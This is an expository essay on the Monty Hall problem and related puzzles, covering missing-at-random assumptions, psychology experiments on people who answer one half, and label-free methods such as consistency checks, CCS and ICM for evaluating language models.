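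Nine models of why people had not answered the survey gave estimates from 74.1 to 89.2 per cent. Four of them reproduced the recorded answers exactly but filled in the missing ones very differently. Those four share a single missing-at-random counterpart, which gives 89.2 per cent, close to the plebiscite result of 88.5. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that missing at random is a sensible main assumption. It is good evidence about this survey, but it came from the vote. The four models fitted the survey equally well, so their fit could not have identified the best estimate.

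Their construction needs a correction, as Monty Hall shows. Suppose a standard host opens doors 2 and 3 equally often, and we fill in the car's position after each report by striking out the opened door. Door 1 gets half of the games after either report, so the completed record has the car behind door 1 in half of all games instead of a third. The report frequencies are right, but the filled-in model does not satisfy CAR, because its host shows a goat behind door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 2.

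*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that the counterpart is missing at random exactly when filling in the blanks leaves the overall distribution unchanged. In the puzzles, this condition is the averaging check on striking out. For finite tables like the Slovenian one, a missing-at-random model with the same fit always exists, but it may need a different overall distribution.

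Even when filling in does leave the distribution unchanged, the individual predictions can be wrong. One of Morikawa and colleagues' examples works with three fair coins, tossed independently. Someone reports all three coins, only the first two, or only the first. In one model, each kind of report has probability 1/3 whatever the coins show. In another, the third coin affects the choice:

| Coins reported | Third coin heads | Third coin tails | Third coin heads, given this kind of report |
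|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| First two | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| First only | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each kind of report still has probability 1/3 overall, and every particular report, such as "heads, then tails" for the first two coins, has the same frequency in both models. The coins are also fair and independent in both. But after a report of the first two coins, the third is heads with probability 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second. An analyst who always says 1/2 when the third coin is missing passes the averaging check under either model. So the starting probabilities and the frequency of every report aren't always enough to identify the right model.

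Statisticians have grounds for assuming that data are missing at random when they know how the gaps arose. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) suggests that an ideal randomised experiment may be the only setting where scientists agree that this assumption is highly credible, and describes it as rarely credible for data from passive observation.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that values can be missing at random given one set of facts but not given a larger set. There is therefore no general foundation, it argues, for some people's claim that the assumption becomes more credible as the analysis takes more known characteristics into account. For example, striking out is right for the forgetful contestant while she knows only which doors are closed, but wrong once she remembers her own first choice.

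### Adding a premise about the process

A critic can reject Rachel's model by adding a premise about the host. The table applies two such premises to the three hosts.

| Host | Any pure check | "He never exposes the car" | "He treats doors 2 and 3 alike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random host | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Door-3 host | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Standard host | Passes | Passes | Passes |

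If the host always opens one of the two unchosen doors, only the standard host satisfies both premises, and for him the answer is 2/3. But the axioms allow either premise to be false, and each of the first two rows describes a complete model in which one premise is false.

The second premise compares answers to two different questions, though it is easy to mistake them for two wordings of the same one. Renumbering the doors throughout the story, including in the description of the host's habits, only rewords the question, so every coherent solver will give the same answer. Asking what a solver would say if the host had opened door 2 instead is a new question. A solver who believes the host opens door 3 whenever he can will answer 1/2 to the original question and be certain that switching wins in the new one, without contradicting herself.

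It also matters who supplies the premise. If Rachel agreed that the host never exposes the car, her likelihoods would contradict that belief, and a pure check could find the contradiction. But she thinks he exposes it in a third of his games. A critic who disagrees has to give her evidence about the host, because her answers reflect only what she believes about him.

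## Whether people who answer one half hold a coherent model

Rachel could tell her critic how often the host exposes the car and what she would conclude if he did. Most people who answer one half don't give this much detail. They may be picturing a host who opens doors at random, or some other process that makes one half correct, without mentioning it. Or they may have no process in mind and just cross out the options the report excludes, then divide the probability equally among the rest. Psychologists call this second approach the uniformity assumption or the equiprobability principle.

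Both habits give one half in the ordinary Monty Hall problem, so an experiment must change something to tell them apart. A solver who pictures a particular host should change her answer if she learns that the host follows a different rule, but someone who counts closed doors has no reason to. Rewording the puzzle without changing the rule shouldn't affect the first solver, though it may change what the second one counts. If an experimenter asks how probable the host's action was for each position of the car, the first solver should give numbers that lead to one half. If she knows that the host always shows a goat, she can't coherently answer one half for every door he might open, because her answers would fail the averaging check.

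### What people answer once they know the host's rule

In *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (1999), the economist Peter Mueser and the sociologist Donald Granberg varied the host's rule for opening a door. They gave 328 undergraduates a series of puzzles, and each student saw only one version of the rule. In the standard version, the host announces that he will open one of the other doors to reveal a goat. In the random version, he announces that he will open one of the three doors at random. In the ambiguous version, as in *Parade*, he announces nothing beforehand. In every version, he then opens door 3 and shows a goat. Although the host in the random version could have opened the contestant's own door, one half is correct there because he opens door 3 a third of the time wherever the car is.

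On the first puzzle, which did not mention the host's motives, 19 per cent of 54 students switched in the standard version, 18 per cent of 56 in the random version and 11 per cent of 53 in the ambiguous one. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. About 80 per cent of students said the chance of winning was 1/2 whether they stuck or switched. Among those who read the standard rule, only 8 per cent gave 1/3 for sticking and fewer than 2 per cent gave 2/3 for switching.

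Anyone who had assumed a random host should have dropped that assumption after reading the standard rule. A student could still defend one half by assuming a host who opens door 3 whenever he can, because the rule doesn't specify how the host chooses between two goats. In 1990, Ichikawa and Takeichi tested a similar idea with the three prisoners problem, in which the jailer might prefer to give one name. They either specified the jailer's rule or asked people to specify it. According to Mueser and Granberg, Ichikawa and Takeichi concluded that beliefs about the jailer's preferences did not explain people's answers.

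The students' explanations support the same conclusion. On the first puzzle, between 75 and 90 per cent wrote that the prize had to be behind one of two doors, so the chances were even. That proportion did not clearly depend on which rule they had read.

People who give a textbook answer may pay no more attention to the rule than people who answer one half. In a 1989 study by Shimojo and Ichikawa, nearly half of the participants correctly left the prisoner's chance of a pardon at 1/3. But people who reasoned that the jailer's reply was irrelevant still answered 1/3 when an explicit rule made him favour one name, which made 1/3 wrong.

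Repeated play gives contestants direct evidence about the host, because a host who opened doors at random would soon reveal the car. Mueser and Granberg report that Granberg and Brown (1995) found some learning over repeated games, although many contestants still kept their first door after many trials.

### People who know the host's probabilities

Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, asked people for the numbers that a complete model would need. He recruited American adults online who said they had never heard of the problem. In his version, the contestant has chosen door A and the host opens door C. The 50 people in the untrained group first said how likely the host was to open door C if the prize was behind door A, and how likely if it was behind door B. They then gave the probability that the prize was behind each of those doors.

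Forty of the 50 participants correctly said that the host had a 50 per cent chance of opening the door he did if the prize was behind the contestant's door, and a 100 per cent chance if it was behind door B. Yet they judged the two closed doors equally probable. Since the doors start with equal chances, the host's probabilities imply 2/3 for door B, so these 40 people contradicted themselves. Assuming a different host would not make their answers consistent, because they had described the standard one. None of the 50 gave the correct pair of probabilities for the doors.

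The 80 per cent figure doesn't apply to everyone who says one half, because Wilcox kept only participants who could correctly say which doors the host might open. Of the 196 people who finished the survey across the trained and untrained groups, only 102 answered all the comprehension questions correctly and confirmed that the problem was new to them. Wilcox attributes many of the failures to inattention, but someone who thought the host might expose the car could also have failed. The screening may therefore have removed some people with a coherent model for one half.

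A separate group of 50 first learned to imagine, say, 30 games, divide them by where the prize is, and then divide them again by what the host does. They practised on a version of the prisoners problem with different numbers, so they could not copy the answer. Sixteen of them gave the correct probabilities for the doors.

In *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem* (2003), Krauss and Wang changed the puzzle in four ways to guide people to the solution. Readers took the host's point of view, considered each possible arrangement of the prizes, counted cases instead of stating probabilities, and were not told which door the host opened. *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang* (Kemmann, 2024) reports that 38 per cent of the 34 people who read this version justified switching correctly, compared with 3 per cent of the 67 who read the ordinary one.

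Kemmann repeated the comparison online with 75 usable participants and found a smaller difference in the same direction, which was barely statistically significant. An attempt in 2018, with only 19 usable participants, had found no correct justifications.

Leaving out the door number changes the problem as well as its presentation, because one half is then wrong even for the door-3 host. Since the guided version made all four changes at once, the comparison can't show whether readers gave up a mistaken model of the host or just started counting different cases.

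### Counting what is left

Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004), propose that people solve these puzzles in three steps. They divide the possibilities into cases that seem interchangeable, remove the cases they have learned are false, and count the rest. Fox and Levav tested this with a card game at Duke University. An experimenter shuffled an ace, two, three, four and five, then dealt two cards to a visitor and three to himself. He announced that he would look at his hand and turn up one or two cards that weren't the ace. For some visitors he turned up none. The visitor then gave the probability that the experimenter had the ace face down, and could trade hands with him to try to win a dollar.

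The experimenter can always find two cards that aren't the ace, so if he has no bias in which ones he shows, the correct answer is always 3/5.

| Cards turned up | Visitors | Most common answer | Share giving it | Share trading hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3/5 | 81% | 58% |
| One | 35 | 1/2 | 60% | 23% |
| Two | 33 | 1/3 | 64% | 15% |

The most common answers, three out of five, two out of four and one out of three, are what a visitor would get by dividing the number of the experimenter's face-down cards by the total number of face-down cards. Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty likewise found in *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) that people divide the number of prizes by the number of unopened doors.

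A bias in what the experimenter shows could justify 1/3 after some pairs of cards. If he always turned up the lowest cards he could, the right answer would be 1/3 after the two and the three, but 1/2 or 1 after every other pair. The right answers have to average 3/5, so no rule makes 1/3 right after every pair. Yet most visitors gave 1/3 even though Fox and Levav varied the cards. Each visitor saw only one pair, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers and doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

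In a second experiment with 126 visitors, the experimenter either turned up two cards that weren't the ace or only pointed to them. The visitors learned the same thing either way. When he turned the cards up, 66 per cent said 1/3 and 8 per cent said 3/5. When he only pointed, 48 per cent said 1/3 and 26 per cent said 3/5. A visitor reasoning from the experimenter's rule would have no reason to answer differently in the two cases, but a card lying face up is easier to leave out of the count.

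Fox and Levav also changed the wording of puzzles like Bertrand's box and the boy-or-girl problem. In each pair of rows in the table, the first is close to the usual wording, and the second draws attention to a finer list of cases.

| Puzzle | What people were asked about | People | Said 1/2 | Gave the textbook answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards | The card's hidden side | 39 | 59% | 3% |
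| Three cards | Numbered sides | 37 | 24% | 27% |
| Mr Smith | "The other child" | 60 | 85% | 3% |
| Mr Smith | Both children, who are not both girls | 62 | 39% | 31% |
| Three companies | The other manager in Katherine's company | 33 | 64% | 9% |
| Three companies | Which of six managers Katherine is | 35 | 20% | 43% |

The card puzzle is the three-card version of Bertrand's box, with red and white sides. The solver draws the card blind, so the story leaves no ambiguity about how the report came about. Bar-Hillel and Falk had earlier given the puzzle to students in a probability course, and 66 per cent answered 1/2, according to Fox and Levav. The people in the first four rows were business students who were taking courses in decision models or in probability and statistics and had recently been trained in conditional probability.

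Numbering the sides of the cards doesn't alter the draw, yet it more than halved the share who said 1/2. It also raised the share who said 1/3, another wrong answer, from 13 per cent under the usual wording to 35 per cent. With numbered sides, a solver who forgets to exclude the white ones gets 1/3 by counting two sides out of six. The company puzzle has the same structure as Bertrand's box. Two strong managers run one company, two weak managers run another, and the third has one of each. The solver happens to sit beside Katherine, who is strong. Again, the answers depended on whether the question drew attention to companies or to people.

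Written explanations are the most direct evidence of how these people reasoned. For the usual card question, 78 per cent of the intelligible explanations listed possibilities, and 86 per cent of those lists were of whole cards, not sides. Across the card puzzle, Mr Smith's children and a third puzzle about drugs, 70 per cent of the people who wrote such a list gave the answer that comes from striking out the entries that have been ruled out and counting the rest. Another 22 per cent gave the answer that comes from counting every entry.

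### Equal shares or unchanged proportions

People who answer one half in Monty Hall might think that the two closed doors must have equal chances simply because there are two of them. Or they might think that the two doors began with equal chances and that nothing has changed their relative chances since. In *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle?*, Burns (2017) distinguished these explanations by giving doors A, B and C starting chances of 30, 60 and 10 per cent. University students in Sydney imagined that they had picked door A and that the host, who knew where the prize was and had to show a goat, had then opened either B or C. The students gave the chance of winning by switching.

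| How the answer is reached | Chance for door B, if C was opened | Chance for door C, if B was opened | Students, out of 266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 37 |
| Keep the starting proportions | 67% | 25% | 79 |
| Repeat the starting chance | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Correct for the standard host | 80% | 40% | 4 |

Burns counts 93 students who kept the starting proportions, but only 79 answers in his table match the right percentage for the door left closed. On either count, more students kept the proportions than shared the probability equally. Most of the remaining students gave figures, such as a third or two thirds, that fitted none of these methods. Some of them may have partly remembered the answer to the ordinary puzzle.

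A third of the class kept the starting proportions, which would be correct and coherent if the host had opened a door at random. But the students were told that he had to show a goat. With such a host, keeping the proportions raises the probability of door A from 30 per cent to 33 per cent if he opens door C, and to 75 per cent if he opens door B. Both figures are above 30 per cent, so anyone who used this method whichever door he opened would fail the averaging check. Burns showed each student only one of the two cases, and so could not observe the failure in one person.

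The students who repeated the starting chance may have made a simpler mistake. If they also left door A at 30 per cent, their probabilities for the two closed doors add up to 90 or 40 per cent. Burns didn't ask about door A, but he mentions that people facing the ordinary puzzle occasionally give both closed doors 33 per cent, which is incoherent.

Some reviewers objected that unequal starting chances might discourage people from using equal shares. If so, more people may rely on equal shares in the ordinary puzzle than in this one. Neither method accounts for how the host chooses a door.

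### Whether people answer a vague question sensibly

One defense of people who answer one half is that they use experience to fill the gaps in a vague question. Mueser and Granberg suggest two familiar situations that a game-show host might bring to mind. In one, an opponent wants to keep the prize and can choose whether to offer a switch. If the contestant were willing to switch, he would offer only when she had already picked the prize, so she should stick. In the other, the information comes from a source that ignores both her choice and the prize's location, so the two remaining options are still equally likely. About a quarter of the students who named a similar decision from real life mentioned changing an answer in a multiple-choice exam.

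The first situation gives people a good reason to stick but little reason to answer exactly one half, because once a host who plays his best strategy offers the switch, the chance that the car is behind the first door can be anything from one half upwards.

To test whether students thought about the host, Mueser and Granberg told them in later puzzles that he wanted them to win or that he wanted them to lose. In the ambiguous version, 30 per cent switched with a friendly host and 11 per cent with a hostile host. The figures were 28 and 32 per cent in the standard version, and 29 and 27 per cent in the random version. Some students evidently understood that a host's motives matter more when no announced rule restricts him.

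The host's motives also mattered when he offered an extra $100 for switching, which none of the announced rules mentioned. In the standard version, 78 per cent accepted the offer from a friendly host and 56 per cent accepted it from a hostile one.

But most students' probabilities didn't follow the host's motives. Even in the ambiguous version without the money, about three quarters gave sticking and switching equal chances, whether the host was friendly or hostile. With the friendly host, students on average rated switching 8 percentage points more likely to win than sticking, and with the hostile host, 7 points less likely. Equal chances add nothing to these differences, so they come entirely from the roughly one quarter of students who gave unequal chances.

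People's choices are a poor guide to the model behind the probabilities they give. Burns reports that in a modified puzzle he and Wieth used in 2004, 51 per cent of people favoured switching, but most still put the chance of winning at 50 per cent. Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev, in *The Collapsing Choice Theory*, found that adding more doors improved people's choices without changing their probability judgements.

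When the problem had 100 doors and the host opened 98 of them, people still tended to say one half. That answer is correct if the host opens doors at random and happens not to reveal the car, but he would avoid revealing it only one time in 50. Someone who pictured a random host would therefore have to believe that she had just seen something very unlikely.

The defence works better for the Mr Smith problem. The phrase "the other child" suggests that Mr Smith has a particular boy in mind, and one half is correct if he picked that boy at random. Nearly half of the intelligible explanations solvers gave for their answers to this version were, in effect, that one child's sex gives no information about the other's. That argument is sound if he picked the boy that way. Fox and Levav count 1/3 as correct, but Mr Smith's remark doesn't determine which answer is right, and these solvers may have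 read it reasonably.

The averaging check would not expose them either, since the same model can give one half after "a boy" and one half after "a girl". Asking solvers how often a father with one boy and one girl would mention the boy would be more revealing, but Fox and Levav didn't ask. Their second wording may also suggest a different reveal process, so a solver could have a good reason to change her answer between the two wordings.

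This defence does not apply to the three cards, where the story describes the whole process, or to the card game, where the experimenter announced his rule. In both, many people answered as if they were only counting what was left.

### How many one-half answers are coherent

None of these experiments asked the same person both to answer after every possible report and to give the probability of each report. Mueser and Granberg gave each student only one version of the host's rule, so they could not see whether anyone would revise an answer on learning a new rule. It is therefore unknown how often people who answer one half hold a complete, coherent model.

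At most ten of the 50 untrained people Wilcox kept could have held a coherent model, because the other 40 contradicted themselves. For Monty Hall and Bertrand's box, the experiments suggest that only a small minority of one-half answers are coherent. The experiments don't support an estimate for the Boy-or-Girl problem, because someone who has thought about how the father chose which child to mention can give the same answer to every question as someone who has only counted "boy or girl".

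## Language models, label-free methods and the two coherent answer sets

A language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, will answer as many questions about a puzzle as a tester asks, so the tester can collect the complete set of answers that the experiments on people lacked. Researchers already test these systems by asking related questions and comparing the answers, mostly on subjects where nobody has an answer key. Some also train systems on their own answers, favouring those that agree with one another. Both methods are label-free, meaning that they use relations among a system's answers instead of known correct answers.

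### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The model should also give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, because a team must do that to win the tournament. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. We can detect this error before the tournament, but we can't tell from the mismatch which forecast is wrong.

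The framework pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q among answers, chosen so that whenever P holds, the true answers must satisfy Q. In the football example, P is that the first event can't happen without the second, and Q is that the second is at least as probable as the first. A checker can confirm P without knowing the true answers. If the model's answers then break Q, they can't all be right.

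Passing doesn't show that a model's answers are true, because false answers can satisfy Q too. For example, if Monty Hall is a standard host, Rachel's answers are false but still satisfy Q. Fluri and colleagues list this among the limits of their method and warn against trusting a future model absolutely just because it passes simple checks.

The averaging check fits the framework. P is the condition that the questions cover every report one process can produce, and Q is the averaging equation. A check that requires the same answer whether the host opens door 2 or door 3 does not fit, because it adds a premise about the host.

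Such checks find errors even in very strong systems. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, yet when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board in ways that make no difference to the game, its estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed by as much as 69 per cent. They also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. In 10.9 per cent of cases, the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. GPT-4 failed a test of Bayes' rule 58.8 per cent of the time, though that test's score is the square root of the mismatch, so a mismatch of just over 0.04 was enough to fail.

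When GPT-4 was instructed to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, its failures on opposite questions fell to 2.9 per cent. Failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and failures on Bayes' rule rose to 68.6 per cent. The samples were too small to show that the instructions did harm, but the forecasts became more coherent only on the check that the instructions targeted.

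### Eight claims about one story

The same kind of check works on a model that marks statements true or false. Suppose a contestant has picked door 1 and the host always opens one of the other two doors. This time he opened door 3, revealing a goat. The table shows labels for eight claims about this story under each of three hosts.

| Claim | Standard host | Random host | Door-3 host |
|---|---|---|---|
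| 1. The car was equally likely to be behind each door at the start. | True | True | True |
| 2. The host could have exposed the car. | False | True | False |
| 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host was certain to open door 3. | True | False | True |
| 4. If the car is behind door 1, the host was certain to open door 3. | False | False | True |
| 5. The car is now behind door 2 with probability 1/2. | False | True | True |
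| 6. The car is now behind door 2 with probability 2/3. | True | False | False |
| 7. The answer would be the same had door 2 been opened to show a goat. | True | True | False |
| 8. Always switching wins two thirds of all games. | True | False | True |

Several rules connect these claims. Claims 5 and 6 can't both be true. If claim 2 is false, the host had to open door 3 when the car was behind door 2, so claim 3 is true, and so is claim 8. If claims 5 and 7 are both true, switching wins half the time after either goat. Switching wins two thirds of the time overall against a host who always shows a goat, so this host must sometimes expose the car, and claim 2 is true. All three columns satisfy these rules, and any other rule that follows from the story and the axioms, because each column describes a complete model.

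All the columns agree only on claim 1. The standard host's column differs from the random host's on claims 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and from the door-3 host's on claims 4, 5, 6 and 7. Someone who knew whether claims 2 and 4 were true could pick out the right column, but those claims are about the host's habits, which can't be inferred from consistency among the labels.

Consistency does rule out some labelings. Suppose a model copies the standard host's column but marks claim 5 true and claim 6 false. Under its labels, the host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2 and less than certain if it was behind door 1. Given equal starting chances, door 2 must then have a probability above one half, which contradicts claim 5. Most of the untrained people Wilcox questioned contradicted themselves in this way.

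### Scoring the columns

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an early label-free method. (This is the computer scientist Collin Burns, not the psychologist who gave the three doors unequal chances.) A language model turns any text it reads into long lists of internal numbers, called activations. CCS presents each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations each time. It then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations into the probability p⁺ that "Yes" is the true answer and the probability p⁻ that "No" is.

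The training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, averaged over all the claims, as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is zero when one of them is zero. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 1/2 to everything.

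Both terms are zero whether a claim is labeled true (p⁺ = 1, p⁻ = 0) or false (p⁺ = 0, p⁻ = 1). All 256 ways of marking the eight claims true or false therefore get a perfect score, including the three columns and the labeling that contradicts itself. The formula compares each claim only with its own denial. It also doesn't determine which of the two resulting groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported the higher accuracy of the two possible assignments.

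The confidence term also penalises uncertainty about the *Parade* question, even though uncertainty is sensible when the question doesn't settle whether the host could have exposed the car. A probe that assigned a probability of 1/2 to both claim 2 and its negation would have a loss of 0 + 1/4, while one that assigned probabilities of 1 and 0 based on the wrong assumption about the host would have a loss of zero.

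Even so, CCS worked fairly well in its first tests. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth is one of the few features in a model's activations that behave consistently under negation. If so, the probe works because the model has learned to represent truth, and the formula only helps to locate that representation.

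Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compares claims with one another. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score on

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time, asks the language model how probable that label is given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The second part counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true.

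Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, and so is marking lying and cheating as more harmless. The first labeling scores higher because the pretrained model, which was trained only to predict text, already has a concept of harmlessness that includes honesty.

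Counting inconsistent pairs doesn't separate the three Monty Hall columns either, since none of them contains such a pair. It doesn't even detect the self-contradictory labeling, because any two of its eight labels appear together in at least one column. The contradictions appear only when three or more labels are considered together, such as those of claims 2, 5 and 7, or those of claims 3, 4 and 5 with the equal starting chances in claim 1. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability probably enforces more complex consistencies of this sort.

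Suppose an idealised language model splits all its probability among the three columns, giving 0.90 to the standard host, 0.06 to the random host and 0.04 to the door-3 host. Any two columns differ on at least four claims, so if ICM hides one label, the other seven still identify the column. The model then gives the hidden label probability 1, whose logarithm is zero. All three columns therefore tie with a perfect score of zero, even though the model gives the standard host 15 times the probability of the random one. The self-contradictory labeling scores badly because, whichever label ICM hides, the other seven fit no column.

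*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a related measure that breaks the tie. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model, which is different from coherence in betting. In base 2, the standard column scores −0.15, the random column −4.06 and the door-3 column −4.64. The standard column scores highest only because the model initially gave the standard host the most probability. A model that had learned about the puzzle mainly from the angry letters vos Savant received might start with the opposite preference, and a column containing the answer one half would then score highest.

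Qiu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. They argue that the supervision in seemingly unsupervised methods is already in the pretrained model. Their main theorem guarantees higher accuracy when the model's starting beliefs are closer to the process that generates the true answers. They add that this is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't show that the method beats its rivals in practice. Unlike the idealised model, real language models never give a hidden label a probability of exactly 1, so what they learned in training can affect ICM's scores as well.

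Language models often learn enough in training for ICM to work well. On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on ICM's labels was right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.0 per cent for one trained on the correct labels and 63.0 per cent for CCS. But when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the model's training had linked a poem's quality to the sun, and making the labels consistent could not create that link.

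### When a method settles on the wrong labels

In the poem test, there was no pattern for ICM to find. A method can also find a pattern that is real and consistent but isn't the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods, including CCS, on political comments. Each comment was accurate or inaccurate and leaned left or right, and the two properties were unrelated. Most methods sorted the comments well by political leaning and badly by accuracy, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. Sorting by leaning can be perfectly consistent, and leaning was more prominent in the model than accuracy.

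They also mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed true answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. None of the methods they tried was reliable on this challenge or on the other two they set. Combining several label-free predictors, or adding some training on easier labeled questions, helped only partly. A Monty Hall story that doesn't describe the host poses a similar difficulty, because some of the eight claims can't be settled from the story and the right response is to say so.

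Qiu and colleagues had a small language model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics problems so that each answer fitted the others better. In early trials some runs collapsed, and they suspect that the procedure had settled on answers that were highly coherent but often wrong. After they changed the procedure so that it stayed closer to the model's original answers, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9 per cent, but identifying that round requires an answer key.

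Another family of methods asks a model the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose a model answers a Monty Hall question 16 times and says "1/2" nine times and "2/3" seven times. Training then rewards the nine "1/2" answers, so "1/2" becomes more common in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for its own most probable answer drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the same kind of training as a race between the leading answers.

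*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply as the questions get harder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, concludes that consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness". Still, training on majority answers often improves a model, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it remains unsettled when label-free training works.

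Agreement among repeated answers is also a weaker requirement than coherence. A model can answer "1/2" every time, but its answers to questions about the host may contradict that probability.

### A disguised Monty Hall

The famous puzzles appear many times in language models' training data, so a correct answer may be memorized. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tried to avoid this problem. They tested models from eight companies, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave each of the 16 configurations every problem four times. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard textbook problems but only 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84 on the counterintuitive set.

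Avena and colleagues found that language models were almost perfect on most well-known paradoxes in their usual wording, but that accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the stories were changed. They caution that the changes didn't always disguise the puzzle, since some of the stronger models named the original.

In the altered Monty Hall problem, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. One of the sheep, the "golden sheep", belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants that sheep rather than the car. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other two, choosing at random among those that hide a sheep. The contestant sees that the sheep behind it is the ordinary one.

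| Behind the contestant's door | Starting probability | Probability that the host shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the other doors hide the car and the ordinary sheep, and the host has to show the ordinary sheep. If her door hides the car, he chooses at random between the two sheep. The probability that he shows the ordinary sheep is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Once he has shown it, her door hides the golden sheep with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so she should stay to win it. Several models produced the answer "switch", which is correct for the standard Monty Hall problem.

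This mistake differs from answering one half to the *Parade* question, whose wording leaves gaps that a solver can fill with a random host. The sheep story states the host's rule in full, so a language model that accepts the rule and still says "switch" contradicts itself. It could still pass the simplest checks by giving switching 2/3 and staying 1/3 in every rewording of the story. To expose the contradiction, a checker would have to ask how probable the ordinary sheep was in each row of the table and apply Bayes' rule to the replies. Avena and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show whether the models would have given the right probabilities for the host, as most of Wilcox's participants did.

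They also added wrong suggestions to the questions. Accuracy fell by 11 per cent or less when the suggestion was a wrong answer, alone or with an argument the researchers had made up, and by 34 per cent when it was a wrong answer and explanation that another model had produced. If one model's mistakes can change another's answers this much, agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right, particularly when one has seen the other's reasoning.

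Twenty problems are a small set, and some of the official answers depend on unstated assumptions about how information is revealed. In one problem from the full collection, *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids. Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia, and the question is how likely it is that both are. The official answer is 1/2, which is correct if Bob glimpsed one of the two plants at random, because 50 of the 100 other plants are petunias. If he had learned only that at least one was a petunia, the answer would be 1/3.

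In another problem, two coins fall to the ground and a man announces that at least one new coin shows heads. The official probability that both coins show heads is 10/21, which assumes that he would say this whenever it was true. If he had looked at one coin at random and reported what he saw, the answer would be 1/2. The phrase "at least one" favours the official answer, but a language model that answered 1/2 might have been using a complete set of assumptions of its own. Each problem counts for at most 0.05 of a score, so even if both official answers were unfair to the language models, they would explain only a small part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.96.

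The results cover models available in the first half of 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the same problems. *Formulation of probability theory problem with subtle condition* (2024) tested the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on related puzzles.

### What a fair test needs

The usual wording of Monty Hall is a poor test of a label-free method. A language model's training data probably contains far more explanations of the standard host than of any other, so a method that drew on memorized explanations would find the standard answers and appear to have reasoned its way to them. The test needs an unfamiliar story, preferably a new one each time, because Avena and colleagues have published their problems and future models may train on them.

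The story must also describe the reveal process, including how the host chooses between doors when he can open more than one and whether he might expose the prize. Otherwise no single column of answers is correct, and the official labels only reflect the tester's assumptions about the host. The tester needs correct labels to score the results but must not give them to the method.

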